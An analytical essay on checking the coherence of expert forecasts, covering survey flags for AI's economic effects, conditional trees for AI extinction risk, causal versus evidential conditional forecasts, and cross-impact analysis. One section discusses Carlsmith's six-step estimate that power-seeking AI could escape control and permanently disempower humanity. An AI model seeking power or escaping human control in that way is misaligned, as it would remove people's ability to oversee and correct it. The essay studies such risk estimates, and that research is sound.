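- Flag 2: q < min(q₁, q₂, q₃) or q > max(q₁, q₂, q₃)
- Flag 3: neither q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₃ nor q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ q₃
- Flag 4: the direction from q₁ to q₃ contradicts that of more than 85% of participants
- Flag 5: the direction from q₁ to q₃ in 2030 differs from the direction in 2050
- Flag 6: a forecast is below L or above U, the bounds for that outcome
- Flag 7: u + w + b + s > 100%, where u is unemployment and the others are the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs

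### A very loose test and an exact one

Flag 1's tolerance is very wide. For a stated growth forecast of 2.5%, it is 12.5 points in each direction, so the flag fires only if the implied forecast is above 15% or below −10%. For an outcome that cannot be negative, the flag fires only if the implied forecast is more than six times the stated one. A forecast of 61% labour force participation can never trigger it, because the implied rate would have to exceed 366%. If all of a person's answers are within Flag 6's bounds, Flag 1 cannot fire for seven of the 15 measures, including wealth inequality and household income. However, a forecast of zero growth has no tolerance.

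Some tolerance is necessary because the formula is exact for means but not for medians. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to rapid progress with growth of about 10%, and otherwise expects growth close to 2%. The implied forecast is 2.8%, but the person's overall median should be only slightly above 2%, because 90% of the probability is near 2%. A strict version of Flag 1 would wrongly flag these answers as incoherent.

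Flag 2 has no such problem. To prove that it holds for medians, take any value x that is lower than all three scenario medians. In each scenario, the chance that the outcome is x or less is below 50%. The overall chance is the average of these three chances, weighted by the scenario probabilities, and an average of numbers below 50% is also below 50%. So x cannot be the overall median. The same argument in reverse rules out any value higher than all three medians. (This assumes that each forecast has only one median, which is true unless it has a gap exactly at the halfway point.)

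The proof holds for any scenario probabilities, but the scenarios have to be exhaustive. The survey meets this condition because the imagined panel must pick one of the three. A respondent who read the descriptions more literally might assign some probability to AI stalling completely. That person could expect 2% growth with slow progress, more with faster progress, and 1.9% overall. The misreading would then trigger Flag 2, even though the beliefs are coherent.

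Medians alone imply no stricter rule. A respondent could forecast median growth of 2% with slow progress, 3% with moderate and 10% with rapid, give rapid progress only a 5% chance, and yet put the unconditional median at 9%. A joint distribution can fit these answers, but only if slow and moderate progress each bring almost a 50% chance of growth above 9%. The forecast is therefore possible but implausible, and a Flag 1 with a narrower tolerance would be a good way to query it.

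### Flags for unusual opinions

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that flags 3 to 6 mostly catch unusual views. They wanted, among other things, to make sure that such answers were not typing errors.

A sensible forecast can trigger Flag 5, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. One economist in the survey expected AI to reach the same level by 2050 in all three scenarios. Someone with that view might expect faster growth in the rapid scenario than in the slow one before 2030, but slower growth in the late 2040s, when AI in the slow scenario would still be catching up.

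Flag 4 compares a person's answers with other people's, so it does not test whether that person's own answers are coherent. The survey instructed respondents to enter −100% for growth if they thought human economic activity would cease, but anyone who gave that as a median would trigger Flag 6.

Flag 7 depends on its four percentages sharing a denominator, and they do. Each is a share of the labour force, which includes the unemployed. In January 2024, white-collar jobs made up 20.8% of the labour force, blue-collar jobs 12.9% and service jobs 46.3%, while unemployment was 3.7%. These total about 84%, and most of the remaining people work for the government or in farming. The numerators are less comparable, because the job figures come from employers' payrolls, which count a person with two jobs twice.

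Medians complicate this check too, because they can sum to more than 100% and still be coherent. But in practice the flag is more likely to be too lenient. Someone whose four figures sum to 99% is not flagged, even though that leaves only 1% for all government and farm workers.

In the paper's chart, the share of those workers falls from 17% in 2025 to 9% in 2050. This share is what remains after subtracting the economists' other medians from 100%. The survey had no question about this group, so part of the fall may come from adding up medians.

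### Feedback and exclusions

After collecting the answers, the researchers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers had triggered any of the flags. They explained the check, listed the flagged answers, and encouraged people to change any that resulted from a misunderstanding or typing error. They told people to leave an answer alone if it reflected their true beliefs. Anyone who reported spending substantial time on the review could receive another $50. The researchers did not contact the public, although its forecasts had several of the same problems.

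Only Flag 2 could lead to exclusion. If someone's forecasts for an outcome still failed it, the researchers dropped all of that person's forecasts for that outcome and year but kept the rest. The line charts go further and omit anyone whose forecasts are partly missing. The effect on the growth chart was as follows:

| Group | People before | People after | Rapid growth forecast for 2030 | Rapid growth forecast for 2050 |
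|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 3.5% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 4.0% → 3.7% | 5.4% → 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 3.9% → 3.7% | 4.5% → 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 3.8% → 3.5% | 5.0% → 4.5% |

The chart excludes 35% of the public respondents, but this overstates how many failed the consistency checks in any one year. For 2030 alone, 295 members of the public had usable growth forecasts, so about 26% failed. The chart excludes a much smaller share of economists, but the two groups are not fairly comparable because the economists could correct their answers first. Karger and colleagues do not report how many experts did so.

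The rapid-growth forecasts fell in almost every case. The emails might have pushed some experts toward the majority, because explaining Flag 4 meant telling them that most participants disagreed. But the public's forecasts fell by a similar amount without any emails, so exclusions alone can produce a change of this size. All the changes are small compared with the economists' uncertainty. For 2050, their median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth under rapid progress were 1% and 7%.

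The headline results would therefore have been much the same without the checks. Individual coherence matters more for the paper's analysis of why forecasters disagree.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, had argued that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will progress, and much less about what it would then do to the economy. To test this, Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts and divided their variance into four parts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it grows both when individuals are uncertain and when they disagree. The appendix illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters of GDP growth:

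| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Mean growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 points |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 points |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 points |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 points |

Forecasters A and B give rapid progress an average chance of 25%. A gave it four times the probability that B did, so A's forecast has four times the weight in that scenario, and the pooled mean there is 7.6%. For slow or moderate progress, the pooled mean is 2.24%, which is 5.36 points lower.

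The calculation gives a total variance of about 6.05, split as shown below. The last column shows the real results for the economists' growth forecasts for 2030.

| Source of variance | Calculation for A and B | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47 | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19 | 3% | 16.1% |
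| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 0.165 × 5.36² = 4.74 | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about scenario probabilities | 0.0225 × 5.36² = 0.65 | 11% | 0.3% |

In the second row, 0.64 and 0.04 are the variances between A's and B's means in the two scenarios. In the third, 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9. In the fourth, 0.0225 is the variance of the two probabilities for rapid progress.

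Unlike A and B, who disagree mainly about the pace of AI, the economists disagreed far more about its effects. Disagreement about effects accounted for 16.1% of the variance in their growth forecasts, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about pace. For labour force participation in 2050, the shares were 39.7% and 0.2%. This is good evidence that Cunningham's view does not describe these economists, although most of the variance in their growth forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty.

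The method counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario because the survey did not ask for 10th or 90th percentiles for either. The economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 17% to 60%. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart, so the miscounted disagreement probably accounts for about 1.5% of the total variance, which is several times the 0.3% but much too little to reverse the result.

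Karger and colleagues raise the related problem that two people who assume rapid progress may imagine different capabilities. They think the effect was limited, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenario in the same way, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

### Contradictions in the spread of a forecast

The researchers worked out the merged scenario by fitting a distribution to each person's percentiles and removing the part due to rapid progress. This exposed contradictions that the flags had missed. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens, but expects 3% growth overall with a standard deviation of one point. Growth in the merged scenario must then average about 1.7%. The gap between 1.7% and 6% alone makes the overall standard deviation almost two points, so matching the stated one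 point would require the merged scenario to have a negative variance, which is impossible.

According to the main text, 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions failed in this way, depending on the question and year, but an appendix table gives about 6% to 16%. For the public, the table gives 22% to 42%. The researchers excluded all the failing distributions from the decomposition.

Some of the excluded respondents may have been coherent. Someone might give an 8% chance to rapid progress with 15% growth and still put their 90th percentile for growth at 4%, because nearly all of the extreme growth lies above that percentile. A bell curve fitted to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would miss this extreme growth and make the forecast look contradictory. Excluding such respondents removes some of the most extreme views about AI, but it is unclear whether this makes disagreement about the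 pace of AI progress or about its effects look smaller.

A simpler check needs no fitted curve. If a forecaster gives rapid progress more than a 20% chance, they must give more than a 10% chance to growth at or above their median for that scenario, because half of the scenario's probability lies there. Their unconditional 90th percentile therefore cannot be lower than that median. The survey collected all the numbers for this check, but the flags use only medians.

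### Links between outcomes and policies

Apart from Flag 7, the flags treat each outcome separately, even though some are closely related. For example, economic output equals output per hour times hours worked. The economists' median forecasts for 2030 under rapid AI progress were 3.2% annual growth in output per hour, 59.1% labour force participation and 6% unemployment. At the start of 2025, participation was 62.6% and unemployment was about 4%, so the share of adults with jobs would fall by about 1.6% a year.

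The economists' median of 3.3% GDP growth would require the adult population to grow by about 1.7% a year, roughly twice its pace over the past decade, unless people worked longer hours. The medians are in tension but don't contradict each other, because they come from different questions and the productivity figure leaves out farms and government. Running the same calculation on each person's answers would have identified people worth asking about the tension.

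The policy forecasts may also be inconsistent with the growth forecasts. Assuming rapid progress, the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 was 3.3%, but it fell to 3.0% if the US adopted none of the six policies by the end of 2026. Under rapid progress, they expected retraining support and the Manhattan Project to add 0.2 percentage points each, and the other policies to add nothing. They gave those two policies chances of 10% and 15%, so together the policies would raise expected growth by only about 0.05 points. The gap of 0.3 points is hard to explain, even though medians don't combine the way averages do and new policies are more likely if AI advances quickly. Respondents may have answered the policy questions without looking back at their earlier forecasts.

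Flags 1 and 2 could not have caught this, because they need forecasts for all three scenarios, and the policy questions covered only rapid progress and the unconditional case. The policy conditions also do not cover every possibility, since the survey did not ask what would happen if the US adopted two or more of the policies. The researchers told respondents to ignore the circumstances that might lead to a policy, so the answers are closer to estimates of the policy's effect than to ordinary conditional forecasts.

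One policy question allows an exact check. The survey asked for the probability of each scenario if the US launched the Manhattan Project. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the project a 15% chance can give rapid progress at most a 67% chance (10/15) if the project goes ahead. None of the seven flags tests for this limit.

The survey has no question about how two economic outcomes depend on each other. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress had a median forecast of 46.6% for participation in 2050, compared with 58% among the others. So economists who expected faster growth also tended to expect fewer workers. But this compares different people, and an economist in either group might think that growth and participation would rise together.

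## Asking experts how events depend on each other

To learn how an economist thinks growth and employment are linked, researchers have to ask that economist joint or conditional questions. They can ask every such question only in the smallest surveys, so the methods differ mainly in which questions they leave out.

### The price of a full joint distribution

Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. To specify the full joint distribution, an expert has to give probabilities for 1,023 of them, and the last follows because the probabilities sum to one. Asking only for the probability of each event and the probability that each pair of events both happen requires 55 numbers, 10 for the single events and 45 for the pairs.

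Those 55 answers can narrow the joint distribution considerably, but they do not determine it. In the linked distribution from the first section, there is a 40% chance that AI does most AI research (M), a 30% chance that a licensing law exists (L), and a 20% chance that AI causes a $10 billion incident (I). Given only these numbers, the chance of all three could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The chance of both events in a pair is 18% for M and L, 16% for M and I, and 12% for L and I. Given these as well, the chance of all three must be between 8% and 12%. It cannot exceed the 12% for L and I, and if it were below 8%, the chance of an incident with neither M nor L would be negative.

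An expert can state the probability that two events both happen, or the researcher can derive it from a conditional question. For example, a 40% chance of M and a 40% chance of I if M happens imply a 16% chance of both. If the expert also gives I a 6.7% chance without M, the three answers imply a 20% chance of I overall. The researcher can then check for coherence by also asking the expert for the overall chance of I. Cross-impact matrices extend such questions to every pair of events.

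In a *chain* of conditional questions, experts estimate the chance of A, then of B if A happens, then of C if both happen, and so on. Multiplying their answers gives the chance that every event happens. A chain of ten events needs only ten answers, but their product is the probability of just one of the 1,024 combinations of events happening or not happening.

A *Bayesian network* covers all the combinations with fewer numbers by leaving out weak dependencies between events. The researcher draws an arrow from each event to the events that depend directly on it. The expert then estimates each event's probability under every combination of outcomes of the events with arrows into it. If no event has more than two incoming arrows, ten events need at most 35 numbers. Any answers from 0% to 100% are coherent, because multiplying them according to the network gives a joint distribution.

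The saving is safe only if the missing arrows are unimportant. Suppose a researcher draws arrows from M to I and from I to L, but none from M to L. The network needs five numbers instead of seven. Even with the correct numbers from the linked distribution, it gives a 15% chance of both M and L. The true figure is 18% and independence would give 12%, so leaving out one arrow has lost half of the connection between automated research and the law. The researcher could have found the problem by asking how likely the law is if there is no incident, both with M and without it. In the linked distribution the answers are 33% and 18%, but the network uses one number for both.

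### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute applied conditional trees, a simplified kind of Bayesian network, to the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the earlier events that would be most informative about that risk. Each branch of a tree shows how much an event would raise or lower the probability of the final outcome. Interviewees learned the format in about ten minutes.

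The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The researchers then asked for events that would greatly raise this estimate and were at least 10% likely to happen by certain dates, usually 2030, 2050 and 2070. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions, but interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, then used quick forecasts, which took about a minute per question, to help cut the list to 13.

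Eight superforecasters then answered all 13 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each, and 11 experts answered three or six chosen at random. For each event, respondents gave its probability and the probability of extinction if it happened. The survey software checked that the product of these two probabilities did not exceed the person's overall probability of extinction, and asked for a revision if it did. The illustrative panel broke this rule when it gave a 60% chance of an incident if M happens.

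### How much an answer is worth

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how far the answer would move a forecaster on average. Let U be the final outcome and C the earlier event. The formula uses a standard measure of the distance from an old probability q to a new one p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

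Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

For example, the final outcome could be the $10 billion incident. In the linked distribution, its probability is 20%, rising to 40% if M happens and falling to 6.7% if not. The two distances are 0.105 and 0.071, so the value of learning whether M happens is 0.4 × 0.105 + 0.6 × 0.071, or 0.084. The maximum value for any question is 0.500, the value of learning for certain whether the incident will happen. Learning whether M happens therefore provides about 17% of the maximum.

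The licensing law also raises the incident's probability to 40%, but it provides only 10% of the maximum. The law is less likely than M, and its absence lowers the incident's probability less, to 11%.

A question about an unlikely event can score well if the event would change a forecast enough. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet. If that happened, this person's probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this respondent, because half of their total extinction risk came from scenarios where the event occurs.

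### Concerned experts and sceptical superforecasters

The experts' average probability of extinction was 17%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. The two groups also disagreed about which events would be informative. The table gives the average factor by which each event would multiply the respondents' risk estimates, followed by the event's value of information as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
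|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of basic services or rights by 2030 | ×13.4 (3.6%) | ×1.9 (1.3%) |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 | ×1.9 (1.4%) | ×0.8 (0.2%) |
| Developers shut down a costly power-seeking AI by 2050 | ×2.4 (1.6%) | ×1.4 (3.0%) |
| AI investment is high and safety efforts are weak by 2070 | ×1.3 (0.5%) | ×4.2 (10.2%) |
| No *aligned* general AI (one that reliably does what people intend) exists by 2070 | ×0.8 (0.4%) | ×1.5 (14.7%) |

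The superforecasters put most weight on visible harm, while the experts put more weight on whether researchers had made AI safe. In the last row, the same event would make one group more worried and the other less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned general AI as a sign that no general AI existed. Two marginal forecasts would not have revealed this disagreement.

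The evidence for any particular ranking is weak. Four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. The researchers had also chosen experts who were worried about AI and superforecasters who were not, so the results cannot separate the effects of expertise from those of prior opinion. All eight superforecasters had already debated AI risk with concerned experts in the project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, so unfamiliarity with the arguments is unlikely to explain their answers.

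The averages in the first row also show why published conditional figures shouldn't be multiplied. On average, the superforecasters gave that event a 16% chance and multiplied their risk estimates by 13.4 if it happened. Since 0.16 × 13.4 is 2.14, futures with the event would seem to contain 214% of the total risk. This happens because of the one respondent who gave the event a 0.5% chance and a hundredfold increase in risk. The others thought the event was likelier, but on average it barely changed their estimates.

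The method found more informative questions than those on forecasting websites. Superforecasters rated the interview questions for 2030 as nine times more informative, on average, than popular website questions about AI with similar dates. But website users usually choose questions that interest them for their own sake, so their questions are easy to improve on.

### Asking about every combination

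Separate conditional questions cannot show whether two warning signs together are worse than either alone. Seven of the superforecasters therefore estimated the probability of each of the sixteen possible combinations of four events, and then the probability of extinction given each combination. These answers determine the full joint distribution of the four events and extinction. The researchers ensured that the sixteen probabilities summed to 100% and showed each person the overall risk of extinction that their answers implied.

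The pooled risk would be 10.7 times its starting value if all four warning signs occurred, and 0.3 times if none did. The starting value was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%. The surveys were at least seven months apart, so AI news may have changed their minds, but McCaslin and colleagues think the exercise itself might have done so. If it did, asking about dependence can change a forecaster's marginal probabilities as well as record their existing joint distribution.

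Later studies have mostly asked about a few conditions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* followed a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

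In its 2026 survey on major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. All these studies focus on how outcomes depend on AI capabilities and provide much less information about how the outcomes depend on each other.

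### A risk estimate in six steps

The best-known chain of conditional forecasts about AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he estimated the chance that AI systems would escape human control and permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
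|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
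| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he put low and high values into the chain, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Multiplying the answers is exact if each one really assumes that the earlier steps happened. But people may find this hard to imagine, and give something closer to the probability they would have given without the assumption. Suppose a forecaster thinks that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability. A catastrophe takes three steps, each with an 80% chance if control is hard and 20% if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance by itself, and multiplying these as if the steps were independent gives 12.5%. The correct probability of all three is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³,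 or 26%, which is more than twice as high. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the second step has a 68% chance, and after both the third has a 76% chance.

Carlsmith tried to avoid this problem. He gave the fourth step 65% partly because a world where the second and third steps are true is probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. He also warned that a longer chain can give a lower answer for no good reason. Someone reluctant to go above 95% for any step would give six near-certain steps a combined probability of at most 74%, and twenty at most 36%.

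Shortening the chain is risky because a single broad question can hide how many things have to go wrong. A forecaster who finds the overall story convincing may give it 30% without noticing that it requires five separate developments. Asking a forecaster to assume that the earlier steps have happened can also lead to overestimates, if the forecaster becomes absorbed in the story and forgets how people might respond. Much of the 35% probability Carlsmith gave to the fourth step failing came from the possibility that people would respond to smaller accidents in time.

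Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The exact products are slightly incoherent, at 4.6% for the short version and 5.1% for the long one. The short version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every case in the long version and should be at least as likely. Rounding is enough to explain the conflict, since changing the 20% to 23% would remove it. The agreement between the two versions is only weak support for the estimate, because he already had the six-step answer in mind and was trying to be consistent.

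A chain of conditional forecasts cannot fail a coherence test on its own, because any probabilities assigned to its steps are consistent with each other. Testing it requires a second estimate of the final event's probability, such as one from a shorter chain or a direct question.

Even a perfect chain gives the probability of only one route. Power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without strong incentives to build it, for example if scientists built it out of curiosity. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI or in which AI does harm without seeking power, so his figure doesn't cover all existential risk from AI.

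### What a law does and what its passage reveals

Conditional forecasts about policies are easy to misread. In the linked distribution, an incident is more likely with the licensing law than without it, perhaps because incidents lead to laws. The same pattern can also arise if the law always comes first, because legislators may pass it when AI already looks dangerous.

Here is an example in which the law always helps. AI turns out to be either dangerous or fairly safe, and the law cuts the chance of an incident by a fifth in both cases:

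| | Dangerous (40% likely) | Fairly safe (60% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of an incident with the law | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of an incident without it | 50% | 5% |

The law has a 30% chance of passing. If it passes, there is an 80% chance that AI is dangerous. An incident has a 40% chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 4% chance if it isn't, so the chance of an incident given the law is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 4%, or 33%. The chance is 15% without the law and 21% overall. An accurate forecaster would therefore say that an incident is more than twice as likely if the law passes than if it doesn't.

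A legislator wants to know what would happen if the law passed regardless of how dangerous AI is. The chance of an incident would then be 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 4%, or 18%, compared with 23% if the law were certain to fail. This comparison is *causal*. An *evidential* comparison would also treat the law's passage as evidence about the world. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* writes the evidential probability as P(incident|law) and the causal one as P(incident|do(law)).

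The two can differ even when only the law's effect is uncertain. In an example from the same post, a law would raise the chance of some outcome from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs only if the answer is 10%. The forecast given that the law passes is therefore 10%, but forcing the law through without the study would give an expected chance of 9%.

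Conditional trees have the same limitation. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links to be causal, so preventing one of their warning signs would not necessarily reduce the risk. The gap between forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress also isn't purely an effect of the speed of progress, since a world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition.

### Questions that come closer to the effect

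The simplest improvement is to specify which event comes first. A survey can ask whether a law passes by the end of 2027 and whether an incident happens in 2029 or 2030, instead of asking whether each happens by 2030. The later incident cannot have caused the law. However, Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that ordering the events does not rule out a hidden common cause. In the example above, the forecasts are misleading even though the law always comes first.

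A survey can also ask about the common cause. If it asks for the chance of an incident with and without the law, first assuming that AI is dangerous and then assuming that it is fairly safe, the answers are the four numbers in the last two rows of the table, and readers can see the law's benefit. This approach requires more questions, and "dangerous" needs a definition that someone can check. Dynomight dislikes it because the questions must cover everything that affects both the law and the incident, but nothing that the law changes.

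Choosing at random removes the problem. A decision-maker can announce that they will roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin toss will decide and the bets will stand. Otherwise, the decision-maker will choose as usual and cancel all the bets. Forecasters then have a reason to predict the option's effect, because the result of a coin toss gives no information about the world. No legislature would pass a licensing law this way, though a regulator might choose at random which AI companies to inspect first. For legislation, a close vote can substitute for the coin toss. Forecasters can bet on what happens if a bill passes or fails by a few votes, although a narrow result may have effects of its own.

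The difficulty is greater when the forecasts guide the decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment with two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. There was a 59% chance that coin B always landed heads and a 41% chance that it always landed tails. The organiser would flip whichever coin had the higher market price and refund all bets on the other, but would reveal which kind of coin B was a day before trading closed. Before that, traders pushed B's price far above A's. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back, so a bet on B counted only when B was sure to land heads.

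Hanson argues that this bias arises only when new information appears after traders set a price and before someone decides. It should disappear if the decision comes immediately after trading and people with inside information can trade. When the decision date is uncertain, he suggests opening a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. Rewarding individual forecasters is harder. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved in 2014 that scoring can make honesty the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, with larger scores for options that were unlikely to be chosen.

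AI regulation could run into the same problem. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulation should be triggered by forecasts such as the probability of a biological disaster if a company deploys a model. If regulators block every model with a high forecast, nobody will find out whether those forecasts were right. And if companies deploy only models that pass a final safety test, a forecast made before the test will be lower than the risk of deploying the model untested.

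Surveys can ask for the causal effect directly because they don't have to settle bets. Karger and colleagues did this by telling respondents to ignore the circumstances that might lead to a policy. But the answers do not belong in a coherence test. In the example of the law, the causal answers are 18.4% if it passes and 23% if it fails. Weighting them by the 30% and 70% chances of those outcomes gives 21.6%, while the true chance of an incident is 20.5%. Entering them into a linear program as conditional probabilities would therefore produce a contradiction, even though the forecaster had made no mistake.

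## Cross-impact analysis

*Cross-impact analysis* estimates how each event on a list would change the probability of every other, whereas conditional trees cover how selected events would affect one final outcome. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966. According to Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), they wanted to know whether forecasts could be based on people's views about how events interact.

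Their first version was a game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away to mark its 100th anniversary. Each card described an event and gave its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much to raise or lower the probabilities of other events. Players could also invest in an event to promote it. Each game ended with a stack of events that had happened and a stack of events that had not, which together made a scenario.

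In 1968, Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed the game on a computer, which could play it many times and count how often each event happened.

### The classic procedure

Gordon describes the method as it later developed:

1. List the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Ask experts for the initial probability that each event happens by some future year.
3. For each pair, ask, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" and the same question in reverse. Ten events need 90 answers, which fill a table called a cross-impact matrix.
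4. Have a computer pick an event at random and draw a random number to decide whether it happens.
5. Adjust the probabilities of the other events.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until every event is decided, then play the whole game again many times.
7. Take the share of plays in which an event happened as its revised probability.

The meaning of the revised probability depends on what the experts assumed in step 2. Some studies ask for each event's probability assuming none of the others has occurred. The simulation then adds the influence of the other events, and the revised probability is the actual forecast. Other studies ask for marginal probabilities, which already account for the other events. The simulation then tests whether the initial and conditional answers fit together, and the revised probabilities should be close to the initial ones. Gordon calls this second approach more elegant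 and says it is frequently used.

The two instructions require very different estimates. The linked distribution from the first section gives 40% for automated research (M), 30% for the licensing law (L) and 20% for a $10 billion incident (I). If the experts instead estimate each event assuming that neither of the other two happens, the same distribution gives 26%, 18% and 4%.

If a program is designed for probabilities that leave out the events' influence on each other, giving it marginals counts those influences twice. In the linked distribution, M has a 40% chance and I has a 20% chance. I's chance rises to 40% if M happens, and M's rises to 80% if I happens. Under the original game's rules, an event that doesn't happen leaves the other probabilities unchanged. If the program simulates M first, I therefore gets an overall chance of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%, or 28%. If it simulates I first,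 I's chance stays at 20%. Averaged over the two orders, the program revises I from 20% to 24% and M from 40% to 44%, even though the original numbers were coherent and needed no revision.

The later procedure also adjusts probabilities when an event doesn't happen. If M doesn't happen, the probability of I falls to 6.7%, which brings its overall probability back to exactly 20%. With three events, a small error can remain because the program multiplies the effects of M and L on I, as though neither effect depended on the other. For the linked distribution, the procedure gives I a probability of about 20.3%. So a small revision doesn't prove that the experts contradicted themselves.

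### Contradictions that the simulation hides

Gordon knew that probability theory limits the conditional answers experts can coherently give. If one event has a 50% chance and another has a 60% chance, the first event's probability if the second happens must be between 17% and 83%. These limits are the Fréchet bounds on the probability of both events happening, 10% and 50%, divided by 60%. Experts using the method discover when their answers conflict with such limits and have to decide which answers to change, which Gordon considers a major benefit.

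However, these limits apply to one answer at a time, and the matrix contains two answers about each pair. Both imply a probability that the two events happen together, and by Bayes' rule the two results must be equal:

P(A) × P(B if A) = P(B) × P(A if B)

Gordon's own sample matrix breaks this rule:

| If this event happens | Its initial probability | Event 1 becomes | Event 2 becomes | Event 3 becomes | Event 4 becomes |
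|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 25% | | 50% | 85% | 40% |
| Event 2 | 40% | 60% | | 60% | 55% |
| Event 3 | 75% | 15% | 50% | | 60% |
| Event 4 | 50% | 25% | 70% | 55% | |

All twelve conditional probabilities are within their limits, but none of the six pairs obeys Bayes' rule. The chance that events 1 and 2 both happen is 12.5% when calculated from the first row (25% × 50%) and 24% from the second (40% × 60%). The answers for events 1 and 3 are inconsistent even in direction, since event 1 makes event 3 more likely but event 3 makes event 1 less likely.

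The numbers are only illustrative, and one could defend them as causal effects, which can differ by direction. But Gordon's limits apply only to conditional probabilities.

A simulation can run on this matrix without revealing a problem. Each play ends in one combination of outcomes, so the shares of plays sum to 100% and form a joint distribution. The revised probabilities are therefore coherent even if the experts' answers were not, but the joint distribution does not have the conditional probabilities the experts gave.

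In 1971, Norman Dalkey instead started with a matrix that obeyed the laws of probability and computed a possible set of scenario probabilities from it, according to Roponen and Salo's *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (2023). In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (1976), Jackson and Lawton set out requirements for an admissible set of probabilities and concluded that cross-impact analysis had too many problems to serve as a quantitative technique as it stood. They still recommended it for promoting discussion and thought some results could be a rough guide.

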